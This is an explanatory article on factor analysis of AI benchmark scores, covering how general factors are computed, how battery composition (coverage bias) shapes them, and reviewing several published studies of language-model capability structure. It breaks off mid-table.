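# Benchmark coverage bias in factor analyses of AI capabilities

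## How factor analysis is applied to AI benchmark scores

Factor analysis is a statistical method that explains the correlations between scores on many tests using a few unobserved variables, called factors. Psychologists developed it in the early twentieth century to study human intelligence. Researchers now apply it to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Published analyses usually find one dominant factor, meaning that models that score well on mathematics questions tend to score well on coding and science too. This may be because AI models have a single general ability and differ mainly in how much of it they have, or because the benchmarks analysed resemble one another. Most benchmarks are short, text-based and have no opponent, so their scores might rise and fall together regardless of what else the models can do.

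A benchmark score is different from the capability it is meant to measure. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that AI researchers often treat the two as synonymous, although users care whether a system can do mathematics and hardly care about its score on a particular set of problems. Construct validity is psychologists' term for the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. One of their tools for examining it is factor analysis, which uses many imperfect scores to estimate a smaller number of underlying capabilities.

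### From scores to correlations

The analysis starts from a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. The set of benchmarks is called the battery. The invented example below shows percentage scores for five models on a battery of three benchmarks, with standardised scores in brackets.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 (−1.26) | 55 (−0.63) | 50 (0.00) |
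| B | 30 (−0.63) | 50 (−1.26) | 34 (−1.26) |
| C | 40 (0.00) | 65 (+0.63) | 42 (−0.63) |
| D | 50 (+0.63) | 60 (0.00) | 58 (+0.63) |
| E | 60 (+1.26) | 70 (+1.26) | 66 (+1.26) |

The analyst standardises a score by subtracting the column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation: zᵢⱼ = (xᵢⱼ − mⱼ) / sⱼ, for model i on test j. Every column then has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Real batteries need this step because their scales differ. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyses a leaderboard that includes both accuracy fractions and a rating built from head-to-head judgements of models' work.

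Standardisation also discards information about absolute performance. The bracketed numbers show how the models compare with each other at science, but not whether they are good or bad at it. If all models score the same on a test, the scores have no variance and cannot correlate with anything. Krakauer (2026) makes this point in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* about saturated benchmarks, where the leading models all score close to the maximum. It also applies to a test that every model fails.

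The correlation between two tests is the sum of the products of their standardised scores, divided by the number of models minus one: rⱼₖ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼzᵢₖ / (n − 1). In the example, mathematics and coding correlate at 0.8, and each correlates with science at 0.7. These numbers, with 1s on the diagonal for each test's correlation with itself, make up the correlation matrix. All three correlations are positive, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold.

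### One factor behind three tests

The simplest explanation of such a matrix is a single factor. Each score is then the sum of a part that comes from the factor and a part that does not:

x = loading × factor + remainder, or in symbols zᵢⱼ = λⱼfᵢ + eᵢⱼ.

Here fᵢ is model i's standing on the factor, which also has a variance of 1, and λⱼ is the loading of test j, meaning its correlation with the factor. *AI Cartography* (2026) applies the same equation to the individual questions inside benchmarks and states the assumption that all the benchmarks in effect measure one construct.

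If the remainders are unrelated to the factor and to each other, the correlation between any two tests must equal the product of their loadings. That gives three equations for the example: λ₁λ₂ = 0.8, λ₁λ₃ = 0.7 and λ₂λ₃ = 0.7. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives λ₁² = 0.8, so the loading for mathematics is 0.89. The same method gives 0.89 for coding and 0.78 for science. A squared loading is the share of a test's variance that comes from the factor, which is 80% for mathematics and coding and 61% for science. The remaining 39% for science combines skill specific to the science test with measurement error, which the analysis cannot separate.

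For example, Model A's estimated standing on the factor, a weighted combination of its three scores, is about −0.80, so its predicted science score is 0.78 × (−0.80), or about −0.63. Its actual score is 0.00. Model A is better at science than its general standing would suggest, and a one-factor analysis puts that advantage in the remainder.

Three tests are too few to check whether a single factor explains their correlations. The model has three loadings to fit three correlations, so some set of loadings will fit exactly unless the correlations are rather extreme. With four tests, four loadings must reproduce six correlations, which is possible only if r₁₂r₃₄ = r₁₃r₂₄ = r₁₄r₂₃. Heene (2008) stresses in *A Rejoinder to Mackintosh* that this demanding condition was the content of the original theory of general intelligence, which the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed in 1904. Under the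 theory, no correlation between tests should remain once the factor is held constant, and the theory is testable because data can violate this condition.

A one-factor model can fit test scores well even when no general ability produced them. Shalizi (2007), in *g, a Statistical Myth*, simulated eleven tests using a model that goes back to the psychologist Godfrey Thomson in the 1910s. Each test score was the sum of several hundred small abilities from a pool of 2,766 independent ones. The tests correlated only because they happened to draw on overlapping sets of abilities, yet a single factor accounted for 48% of the variance, and a standard test of fit did not reject the one-factor model.

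A LessWrong post, *g a statistical myth*, quotes the writer Dalliard, a defender of general intelligence, who treats whether people can be ranked on a single scale as a separate question from what the underlying brain is like. Krakauer similarly distinguishes "psychometric g", a statistical regularity in test scores, from "psychological g", a single capacity that causes the regularity. A general factor in benchmark scores could likewise be a good index for ranking models without being a cause of their scores.

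### Components, factors and two kinds of percentage

Many studies of AI benchmarks use principal component analysis (PCA) instead of factor analysis, and some call the result a factor. PCA finds the weighted sum of the test scores that varies most from model to model, with the squared weights adding up to 1. If R is the correlation matrix and v the list of weights, the solution satisfies Rv = ℓv, where the eigenvalue ℓ is the variance of that weighted sum. Each later component is uncorrelated with those before it. The eigenvalues add up to the number of tests, because each standardised test has a variance of 1. In the three-test example they are 2.47, 0.33 and 0.20, so the first component accounts for 2.47 / 3, or 82%, of the variance.

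Any table of scores has a first principal component, so Heene calls its existence a tautology. If all the correlations between tests are positive, every test must also have a positive weight on that component. A large share of explained variance isn't guaranteed, but positive correlations alone can easily produce it. Shalizi generated a thousand random correlation matrices for five imaginary tests, requiring only that the correlations be positive, and fitted a single factor to each. On average, the factor described 47% of the variance.

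Factor analysis estimates the variance that tests share separately from the variance peculiar to each one, whereas PCA components mix the two, measurement error included. Izquierdo, Olea and Abad (2014), in *Exploratory factor analysis in validation studies*, warn that PCA often overstates both the loadings and the variance explained. In the example, the first two tests each have a correlation of 0.92 with the first component and a factor loading of 0.89. For science the figures are 0.88 and 0.78, a larger gap because science has the most unshared variance. The gap is small when tests share nearly all their variance (Preacher and MacCallum, 2003, *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*).

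The word "loading" can also mislead. Krakauer uses it for the weights in v, which are not correlations. In the example, these weights are 0.59, 0.59 and 0.56, and multiplying them by the square root of the eigenvalue gives the correlations just given above. The weights shrink as tests are added to a battery. Five tests with equal weights have 0.45 each, even if all five are almost perfectly correlated with the component.

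Published percentages also have different denominators. Total variance is all the variance in the battery, one unit per test. Common variance is only the part that the retained factors account for. Suppose an analyst extracts three factors from ten tests, and the squared loadings add up to 6.0 on the first factor, 1.5 on the next and 0.5 on the last. The leading factor has 6.0 / 10 = 60% of total variance and 6.0 / 8.0 = 75% of common variance. And if the analyst keeps only one factor, its share of common variance is 100% by construction, as Zhu notes. The small table of five models thus yields three headline figures:

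| Figure for the three-test example | Value |
|---|---|
| First principal component, share of total variance | 82% |
| Single factor, share of total variance | 74% |
| Single factor, share of common variance | 100% |

Studies use three correct but different measures of the variance that a general factor "explains". Krakauer reports the first principal component's share of total variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) fits a common factor and reports its share of total variance, while Kearns reports a share of common variance, under the name "communal variance". Zhu reports a total-variance figure for the first component and a common-variance figure for the first of three factors. Differences between the studies' figures are therefore partly due to how they were calculated.

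### How many factors to keep

Any table with several columns yields several components, most of them small, so the analyst needs a rule for which to keep. The Kaiser rule keeps those with an eigenvalue above 1, on the reasoning that a component below 1 accounts for less variance than a single test does. It would keep one component in the three-test example. Methodologists mostly dislike this rule. The psychologist William Revelle, quoted in a set of slides by McArdle (2016), thought there was no best rule for the number of factors but that this one was the worst. Preacher and MacCallum explain that its mathematics applies to the correlations in a whole population, which analysts don't have, and gives a minimum number of factors, which users mistake for the actual number. In practice the rule has kept too many factors in some cases and too few in others, and the number it keeps depends on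 how many tests are in the battery.

In 1967 J. Scott Armstrong used a fictional analyst, Tom Swift, to show how factor analysis can go wrong. Swift took eleven measurements of each of 63 metal boxes, all of which followed from five basic properties: thickness, width, length, density and cost per pound. He ran a PCA with the Kaiser rule and got three components, which accounted for 90.7% of the variance even though two dimensions were missing. Armstrong blamed factor analysis in general, but Preacher and MacCallum blame Swift's choices, including his choice of measurements, since cost per pound had only one measurement of its own. A variable that affects a single test is by definition not a common factor. They cite advice to include at least four tests for each factor an analyst hopes to find.

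Horn (1965) introduced parallel analysis in *A rationale and test for the number of factors in factor analysis*. The method sets a separate threshold for each factor. The analyst generates many tables of random numbers with the same number of rows and columns as the real one, calculates their eigenvalues, and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds those at the same position in the random tables. Random columns correlate a little by chance, so their largest eigenvalues exceed 1. For 96 models and twelve benchmarks, Zhu found that the 95th percentile of random data was 1.79 for the first eigenvalue and 1.57 for the second. A second factor with an eigenvalue of 1.3 would pass the Kaiser rule but fail parallel analysis.

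With fewer models, chance correlations grow and the threshold for keeping a factor rises, so a real but modest factor can fail to meet it. The five models in the invented example are far too few for serious use. Izquierdo and colleagues put the usual requirement at 100 or 200 test-takers even under good conditions, meaning strongly related tests and at least seven tests per factor. They recommend using parallel analysis alongside other checks, such as examining the correlations that the factors leave unexplained.

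### Skills with no column

Each quantity described so far comes from the columns of the score matrix. If no benchmark in the battery measures a skill, that skill has no column, so it has no correlations or loading.

Suppose models A to E also took a negotiation test against an opponent and scored 41, 51, 31, 21 and 56, respectively. These scores have exactly zero correlation with the mathematics, coding and science scores, so negotiation would have a loading of zero on the factor from the original three tests. An analyst who never ran the negotiation test would still have the same table, loadings and three percentages, and could easily describe the result as a general ability. No retention rule would help, because such rules count dimensions only among the tests included.

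Coverage bias is the error that arises when researchers draw conclusions about capabilities in general from a battery of benchmarks that over-represents some skills and omits others. For example, a researcher may correctly find that one factor accounts for most of the variance in twelve such benchmarks, but introduce the error by generalizing from them to what AI models can do. Izquierdo and colleagues warn that, in psychological testing, leaving out relevant variables or including redundant ones seriously distorts the number and make-up of the factors, and no later choice of method can correct this.

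Two different batteries can produce similar-looking factors without measuring the same thing. Heene imagines two sets of tests with identical correlations inside each set and none between the sets. The first components of the two sets have identical weights and explain the same share of variance, yet they are uncorrelated. To find out whether two batteries measure the same thing, researchers have to give both to the same test-takers.

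Leaving out a skill does not always make the results misleading. If the negotiation scores had closely followed the mathematics scores, a battery without them would have lost very little information. The score matrix contains no evidence about whether a missing skill matters, and the only way to find out is to test the same models on that skill and calculate its correlation with the existing scores.

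## The general factor found in language models and the tests behind it

Researchers who have factor-analysed language models' scores have kept between one and eight factors. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) were the first to try, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They found three factors and concluded that the models' abilities were not monolithic. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found one strong general factor in a sample twenty times as large. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, kept eight factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, which mainly introduces a set of tests adapted from clinical psychology, kept one.

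Two further analyses concern the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates for each model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind it. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham ran a PCA on the scores used to calculate the index. All percentages in the table are shares of total variance.

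| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Dimensions kept | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 text tasks: questions about passages, summaries, school mathematics, pattern puzzles, next-word prediction | Factor analysis | 3 | 33%, 31% and 17% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 written tests: HellaSwag and WinoGrande (sentence completion), GSM8K (school mathematics), nine sets of exam questions from MMLU | Factor analysis with a general factor and a narrower one | 2 | 65.6% for the general factor |
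| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 language tasks, including GLUE (sentence meaning), SQuAD (reading), XSum (summaries), MedQA (medicine), LegalBench (law), MATH and GPQA (graduate science) | Factor analysis | 8 | About 85% for all eight |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10: GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions), AIME 2025 (mathematics), LiveCodeBench and SciCode (code), AA-LCR (long documents), IFBench (following instructions), Terminal-Bench and τ-Bench (multi-step tasks) | Factor analysis | 1 | 75% |
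| Ho and colleagues | 179 | 38, including WinoGrande, GPQA Diamond, FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), SWE-bench Verified (software repair) and GeoBench (images) | Curve fitting with one capability number per model | 1, by assumption | None given |
| Burnham | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards, including GPQA Diamond, FrontierMath, SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld (computer use) and VideoMME (video) | PCA | 1, and a borderline second | About half for the first |

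### Three factors in the early models

Burnell and colleagues used published results from HELM, a project that runs many models on the same tasks. The 29 models came out between 2020 and early 2023, and many were different sizes of the same system, such as GPT-3. They kept 27 of HELM's 34 tasks, dropping those that had missing scores or no clear link to a cognitive ability. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56.

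The first of the three factors, reasoning, covered school mathematics, abstract pattern puzzles and, less obviously, tests of social bias and common misconceptions. The second, comprehension, covered answering questions about a passage and summarising news articles. The third, language modelling, covered how accurately a model predicts the next word of a text.

The gap between reasoning and language modelling is probably due partly to instruction tuning, extra training that teaches a model to follow requests instead of continuing a text. Models with this training tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on the language modelling factor (−0.50). The two factors correlated at only 0.22, and 29 models are too few to distinguish that from zero.

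The later factor analyses in the table could not have found this split because none of them included a test of next-word prediction. So the move from three factors to one can't be put down to changes in the models alone. There may still be good reasons to leave such a test out, since people who use chatbots don't care about next-word prediction for its own sake.

The three-factor result is shaky because the model scored only 0.61 on the Tucker–Lewis index, a measure of fit on which researchers usually want at least 0.95. However, a Bayesian analysis, which copes better with small samples, produced much the same three factors. The factors' names are also open to question. Kearns points out that the comprehension factor includes tasks that Burnell had personally classified as domain knowledge, commonsense reasoning or deductive reasoning. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that their battery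 left out some abilities, such as creative writing.

### A strong general factor, or shared schooling

Ilić and Gignac took their data from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and publish test results. In March 2024 they found results for 3,862 models, many of them slight variations on one another. Counting near-copies separately might inflate the correlations, so they removed close variants until 591 models remained. Two looser filters, which left 1,599 and 2,415 models, gave very similar results.

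All 66 correlations between the twelve tests were positive, with an average of 0.73. Ilić and Gignac had expected a general factor above four narrower ones, for reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge, but that model produced negative variances, which are impossible. Parallel analysis suggested a single factor, but a one-factor model scored only 0.81 on the Tucker–Lewis index, a measure of fit. They then chose a bifactor model, in which every test loads on a general factor and some also load on a separate, narrower one, here for reading and knowledge. They also allowed three pairs of similar tests to correlate beyond what these factors explained. This version scored 0.98, but they had adjusted the model to the same data.

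The squared loadings on the general factor add up to 7.87 out of a possible 12, which gives the 65.6%. General factors in human test batteries usually account for 40 to 50%. Part of the difference comes from measurement. Language models don't get tired, so a test can have thousands of questions, and the scores contain little random error to weaken the correlations. The battery also had no tests of spatial ability, short-term memory or processing speed, and Ilić and Gignac accept that this narrowness may have inflated the general factor's share somewhat. They doubt that narrowness explains the whole difference, because even the purely verbal parts of the Wechsler scales, a standard human intelligence test, correlate with each other at only 0.55 to 0.60.

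The twelve tests are all verbal, and nine of them consist of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The five on history, ethics, health and general knowledge all correlate with each other at 0.94 or more, so together they provide little more information than one test would. Subject labels are a poor guide to this overlap, since the lowest correlation in the battery, 0.35, is between two sets of questions from MMLU's elementary mathematics section.

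Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" rather than intelligence. Gignac and Szodorai had argued earlier that language models may show achievement instead, meaning mastery of what they have already been taught. An intelligence test has to present novel problems, and it is hard to know which problems are novel to a language model because its training data includes so much text. On this reading, a model that scores high on the general factor had training that covered more material, or covered it better.

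Correlations cannot show which interpretation is right. If some pupils went to excellent schools and others to terrible ones, their history and chemistry marks would correlate even if teaching were the only connection between the two subjects. Ilić and Gignac leave the question open.

### How one battery can yield eight factors and another one

Maimon and colleagues tested 60 instruction-tuned models from 24 families on 44 tasks. In 19 of the tasks, the model had to write something, such as a summary, and in most of the rest it had to choose between given answers. They named their eight factors general language understanding, entailment and bias, long-document comprehension, instruction following, specialist knowledge, social and ethical judgement, precision, and graduate-level reasoning.

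Much of the difference between finding eight factors and finding one comes from the choice of method. When an analysis has two or more factors, countless mixtures of them reproduce the correlations equally well, and analysts choose among these by a procedure called rotation. Maimon and colleagues used varimax rotation, which keeps the factors uncorrelated and favors a few high loadings and many low ones on each, making the factors easier to name. But if a general factor is present, varimax tends to spread its variance over the others. A bifactor model instead gives every test a loading on one common factor from the outset.

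Their rule for keeping factors was also lenient, combining the Kaiser rule with a requirement that the factors together account for 85% of the variance. With 44 tests, a factor passes the Kaiser rule by accounting for just 2.3% of the variance. Random scores for 60 models on 44 tests would produce many eigenvalues above 1, the largest around 3. Some of the eight factors are weakly defined. The highest loading on social and ethical judgement is 0.38, for a test of recognising toxic comments.

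Maimon and colleagues recovered nearly the same eight factors when they left out a random 30% of the models or any single task, so the factors are not just noise. They also compared the factors with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, and found a contrast that a single overall score would hide. Across 13 models, the Arena ranking had a correlation of −0.81 with the entailment and bias factor and 0.70 with general language understanding.

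The same comparison also gives some support for using a single score. The average of the eight factor scores correlated with the Arena ranking at 0.73, and a plain average of the task scores correlated more strongly, at about 0.86. Maimon and colleagues attribute this to a few tasks that resemble what voters reward; one question-answering test alone correlated at 0.97. None of these figures is precise, because the comparison covered 13 models.

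*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* uses newer benchmarks and a stricter rule for choosing the number of factors, parallel analysis. It analyzes scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis for 156 models on ten benchmarks that researchers widely treat as standard. Parallel analysis supports only one factor. Loadings on that factor range from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond.

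Two of the ten are agentic benchmarks, in which a model acts over many steps instead of answering one question. In Terminal-Bench it does tasks by typing commands into a computer, and in τ-Bench it deals with a simulated customer. These benchmarks load on the factor at 0.83 and 0.82, which is good evidence that it extends beyond exam questions, at least to work that a model can do through text.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

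The Epoch Capabilities Index starts from a single dimension instead of looking for one. Ho and colleagues assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They estimated GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%.

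The method's main advantage is that it works even when models have been tested on different benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores, which would fill only about a fifth of a table with 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They say that one number can't capture everything a model can do and that they chose it for simplicity. The index therefore isn't independent evidence that a general factor exists, but its accuracy is informative. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, its predictions accounted for 71% of the variation on average.

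Some of the errors followed a pattern by developer. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing problems in real software, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse.

Epoch AI also publishes rank correlations between the benchmarks in its collection. These compare the order of the models instead of their exact scores, and their median is 0.73. When Epoch sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, the median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different ones. (Epoch's notes give these two figures the other way round, but its conclusion that correlations are "nearly as high" across categories fits only this order.) So a model's rank on a coding test predicts its rank in mathematics almost as well as it predicts its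 rank on another coding test. Some of the correlations may rest on as few as five models, and Epoch cautions that a wide spread of release dates raises the correlations.

### The second component and the Claude models

Burnham examined the data behind the index without assuming a single dimension. He kept only benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. Because PCA needs a complete table, he filled each gap with a weighted average based on the five most similar cases. This can strengthen the dominant pattern in the data, since the estimated scores follow it.

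The first component accounted for about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, so it is not far from a plain average. The twelve largest weights ranged from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The component's share of the variance is well below the 75% found for the ten Artificial Analysis benchmarks, even though PCA usually gives the higher figure of the two methods. The wider range of tests may explain the gap, but the two analyses also covered different models.

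Parallel analysis put the second component on the borderline of significance and the remaining ones at the level of noise. These are the largest weights on the second:

| Benchmark | What the model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated firm | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a desktop computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a desktop computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a computer game | 0.33 |
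| VideoMME | Answering questions about videos | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Predicting simple physical events from pictures | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solving research-level mathematics problems | −0.26 |

A model that scores high on this component is better at agentic tasks than its general level would suggest, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Burnham interpreted the component roughly this way until a colleague looked at the results and said, "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5, so Burnham used the word "Claudiness" in his title.

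### Deep and contingent explanations

Burnham offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only try to raise that ability, and if they succeed, the model improves at everything. In a "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and developers have to do unrelated work to improve each one. They do all of it because customers want models that can do many things.

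Benchmark scores can look similar whether skills share a general ability or merely a source of funding. Suppose ten skills have nothing in common, but each developer divides its budget evenly among them. A model's level at each skill is then the sum of a part that depends on the budget and a part specific to that skill. If the first part has three times the variance of the second, any two skills will correlate at 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. A single factor representing spending would fit these correlations perfectly.

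AI systems have shown both narrow and broad ability. AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go but could do nothing else. Early language models were trained only to predict text, yet they beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

Burnham takes the second component as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. This is also compatible with a mostly deep world in which developers can still specialise somewhat. The large sums that developers spend on specialised training data may be better evidence, since a company that could raise one general ability would have less need for such data. But this is also inconclusive, because training on specialised data might also improve performance on other tasks.

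The difference matters for future progress. In the contingent world, models can keep improving across the board, but only if developers keep investing in gains on every benchmark. In the deep world, some of those gains happen without targeted investment.

Burnham proposes telling the two explanations apart by finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and hasn't leaked into training data, then checking whether it correlates with the general component. A strong correlation would support the deep explanation. He sees two obstacles. Outsiders don't know what developers trained their models on, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual for a model. Benchmarks that the best models do badly on also attract more attention, which would bias any collection of unusual tests towards low correlations.

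*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* includes a similar test. Ten models attempted picture puzzles based on Raven's matrices, which require finding the missing piece of a pattern, and their scores had a correlation of just 0.09 with their average on standard benchmarks. Qwen3-VL-235B, an open-weight model, solved 49% of the puzzles, compared with 28% for GPT-5. These results are poor evidence of a skill outside the general factor. With ten models, a correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. Three of the models scored at about the level of guessing, so the test could not rank them, and the puzzles have been public since 2019, so they could have been in the models' training data. Scores on the study's full set of tests, which also covers spatial updating and adapting to changed rules, had a correlation of 0.86 with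 scores on the standard benchmarks.

### What the batteries have in common

Most tests in these studies consist of written questions with answers that software can mark, and the newer batteries focus heavily on mathematics and code. Eight of the twelve benchmarks with the largest weights on Burnham's first component test mathematics or programming.

The studies also share many tests, so they are not fully independent replications. At least 16 of the 27 tasks that Burnell and colleagues analysed are also among the 44 that Maimon and colleagues used. Both of these batteries and Ilić and Gignac's include GSM8K, HellaSwag and questions from MMLU. Maimon and colleagues' battery and the three remaining analyses all include some form of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

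Factor analysis needs a score matrix with few gaps, which helps to explain the similarity. Researchers can only use a benchmark if someone has already run it on many models, and this favours tests that are cheap and quick to mark. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* restricts its factor analysis to benchmarks with scores for more than 100 models. Ilić and Gignac looked for tests of visual processing, short-term memory and processing speed in the Hugging Face data and found none. A test that requires human participants, a robot or several weeks of work would rarely get into such a dataset.

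Epoch's collection is the broadest of these batteries, since it includes video, computer use and games. It is also the only recent battery to show signs of a second dimension alongside a dominant first one. This possible second dimension has computer-use tests at one end and vision tests at the other.

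## How adding or removing tests changes the factors

Burnham's borderline second component had three benchmarks of office work and desktop computer use at one end. If Epoch's collection had contained only one of them, the component might well have been indistinguishable from noise. The number of factors an analysis finds depends on how many tests cover each skill, as well as on how the skills are related.

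### The arithmetic of a larger battery

Suppose p tests all correlate with each other at r. Each row of the correlation matrix contains a single 1 and p − 1 copies of r, so it adds up to 1 + (p − 1)r. Multiplying the matrix by a list of equal weights gives the same weights back, each multiplied by that total. The total is therefore an eigenvalue, and if r is positive it is the largest one:

ℓ₁ = 1 + (p − 1)r

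The other p − 1 eigenvalues all equal 1 − r. If ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.73, the average in Ilić and Gignac's data, the first eigenvalue is 7.57 and the other nine are each 0.27. The first component accounts for 75.7% of the variance, and each test correlates with it at √0.757, or 0.87.

Real correlations are unequal, but the formula still works well with their average, and it never overestimates the first eigenvalue. In *AGC-Bench* (2026), a set of creativity tests, the first eigenvalue was 4.89 across 83 models and six domains, which implies an average correlation of about 0.78. The formula then predicts 4.11 for five domains. Rerunning the analysis without one domain gave 4.07, and the first factor's share of variance barely changed, from 81.5% to 81.4%. Removing a test has little effect on this share if the test correlates with the remaining tests about as strongly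 as they correlate with each other.

Dividing the formula by p gives the first component's share as r + (1 − r)/p. Small batteries therefore look slightly more unified than large ones. At a correlation of 0.73, the share is 80% for four tests and 74% for forty.

Adding tests of an unrelated skill leaves the original component's eigenvalue at 7.57, but each new test adds one unit to the total variance. In the table below, the new tests correlate at 0.6 with each other and at 0 with the original ten.

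| New tests | Original component's share | Eigenvalue for the new skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.7% | none |
| 1 | 68.8% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 63.1% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 58.2% | 2.2 |
| 12 | 34.4% | 7.6 |

Parallel analysis would discard the new skill if it had only one test. With 96 models, Zhu's threshold for a second eigenvalue was 1.57, and a single test unrelated to the others has an eigenvalue of only 1.0. Two tests of the skill just exceed the threshold, and three exceed it easily. With twelve, the skill has the largest eigenvalue in the battery and becomes the first component, even though the models are the same in every row of the table.

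Most skills are probably related to the general factor to some extent, which makes them harder to detect as separate factors. Suppose the three new tests also correlate at 0.4 with each of the original ten. The second eigenvalue falls from 2.2 to 1.42, and parallel analysis with 96 models would keep only one factor, even though the average of the new tests shares less than a third of its variance with the average of the old ones. The second factor would need about five tests of the skill to pass comfortably, which would raise its eigenvalue to 1.97. Large batteries can therefore show finer divisions, which may partly explain why Maimon and colleagues found eight factors in 44 tasks.

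A factor that fails parallel analysis may still carry information. Zhu kept only one factor from twelve benchmarks, but also tested how well the other eleven could predict each of four benchmarks designed to resemble paid work. With scores scaled to a variance of 1, predictions from three factors had a mean squared error 0.037 lower than predictions from one (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). Three factors predicted better than one with linear methods, which were the most accurate, but worse with methods based on decision trees.

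### What a missing test could show

Outside information about an untested skill narrows its possible correlation with the general factor less than one might expect. Suppose a small study finds that a negotiation test correlates at c with one benchmark, which in turn correlates at l with the first component. The negotiation test's correlation with the component must then lie in the range

cl ± √((1 − c²)(1 − l²))

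JLLJ, a pseudonymous writer on statistics, traces the formula to a textbook by Yule and Kendall. The formula is easiest to understand if you treat each correlation as the cosine of the angle between two vectors. If c = 0.5, the negotiation test is 60° from the benchmark. If l = 0.87, as in the ten-test example, the benchmark is about 30° from the component. The negotiation test could therefore be anywhere from about 30° to 90° from the component, depending on its direction. Its correlation with the component could be between 0.01 and 0.86.

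Even if the negotiation test correlated at 0.9 with the benchmark, and the benchmark at 0.9 with the component, the test's correlation with the component could be anywhere from 0.62 to 1.

Coverage bias can therefore make the general factor look stronger or weaker than it is. Leaving out a test unrelated to the original ten raises the first component's share from 68.8% to 75.7%, while leaving out one that correlates at 0.85 with all ten lowers it from 77.5% to 75.7%.

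Running the missing test on the same models removes most of this uncertainty, because that test's correlations with all the benchmarks determine its correlation with the component. If negotiation correlated at 0.5 with each of the ten benchmarks, its correlation with the component would be 0.57.

### Krakauer's four-test and five-test batteries

Krakauer studied how adding a test affects a real battery. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Fewer than half of the possible scores were available. Eight benchmarks had scores for enough of the same models to compare in pairs, and all 28 correlations were positive, with an average of 0.82.

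Two smaller batteries had complete data. One covered 22 models on MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval (short programming problems). The other added GPQA Diamond and covered 19 models. The first component accounted for 93% of the variance with four tests and 90% with five. Parallel analysis kept only one component for each battery.

All five tests, including GPQA Diamond, had similar weights on the first component (0.44 to 0.46), which means each correlated with it at 0.93 or higher.

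Krakauer then added the models one at a time, in order of release, and measured how far the component's list of weights rotated with each addition. The largest rotation was 0.57° with four tests, but with five, adding DeepSeek V3 rotated the weights by 6.4°. He considers this his most consequential result, and thinks the meaning of general capability changed once models began to use tools and long chains of reasoning.

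The rotation shows that adding a few tests to a battery can reveal a change that was not visible before, but 6.4° is a small angle. Spread evenly over five weights of about 0.45, it would change each by about 0.05. The rotation also depends heavily on one model. Removing DeepSeek V3 from the full set turns the component by 5.58°, compared with an average of 1.9° when each of the 19 models is removed in turn. Removing GPT-4, which came out well before the reasoning models, has a slightly larger effect (3.35°) than removing the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 (3.16°). This makes it doubtful that the rotation marks the arrival of a new kind of model.

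### The rise and fall by period

Krakauer also divided the models into four periods and ran a separate PCA on each. The second eigenvalues in the table include a correction explained below.

| Period | Models | First component, four tests | Second eigenvalue, four tests | First component, five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | 0.83 | not calculated |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 (7 for five tests) | 92% | 0.24 | 92% |
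| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 0.42 | 77% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% | 1.41 | not calculated |

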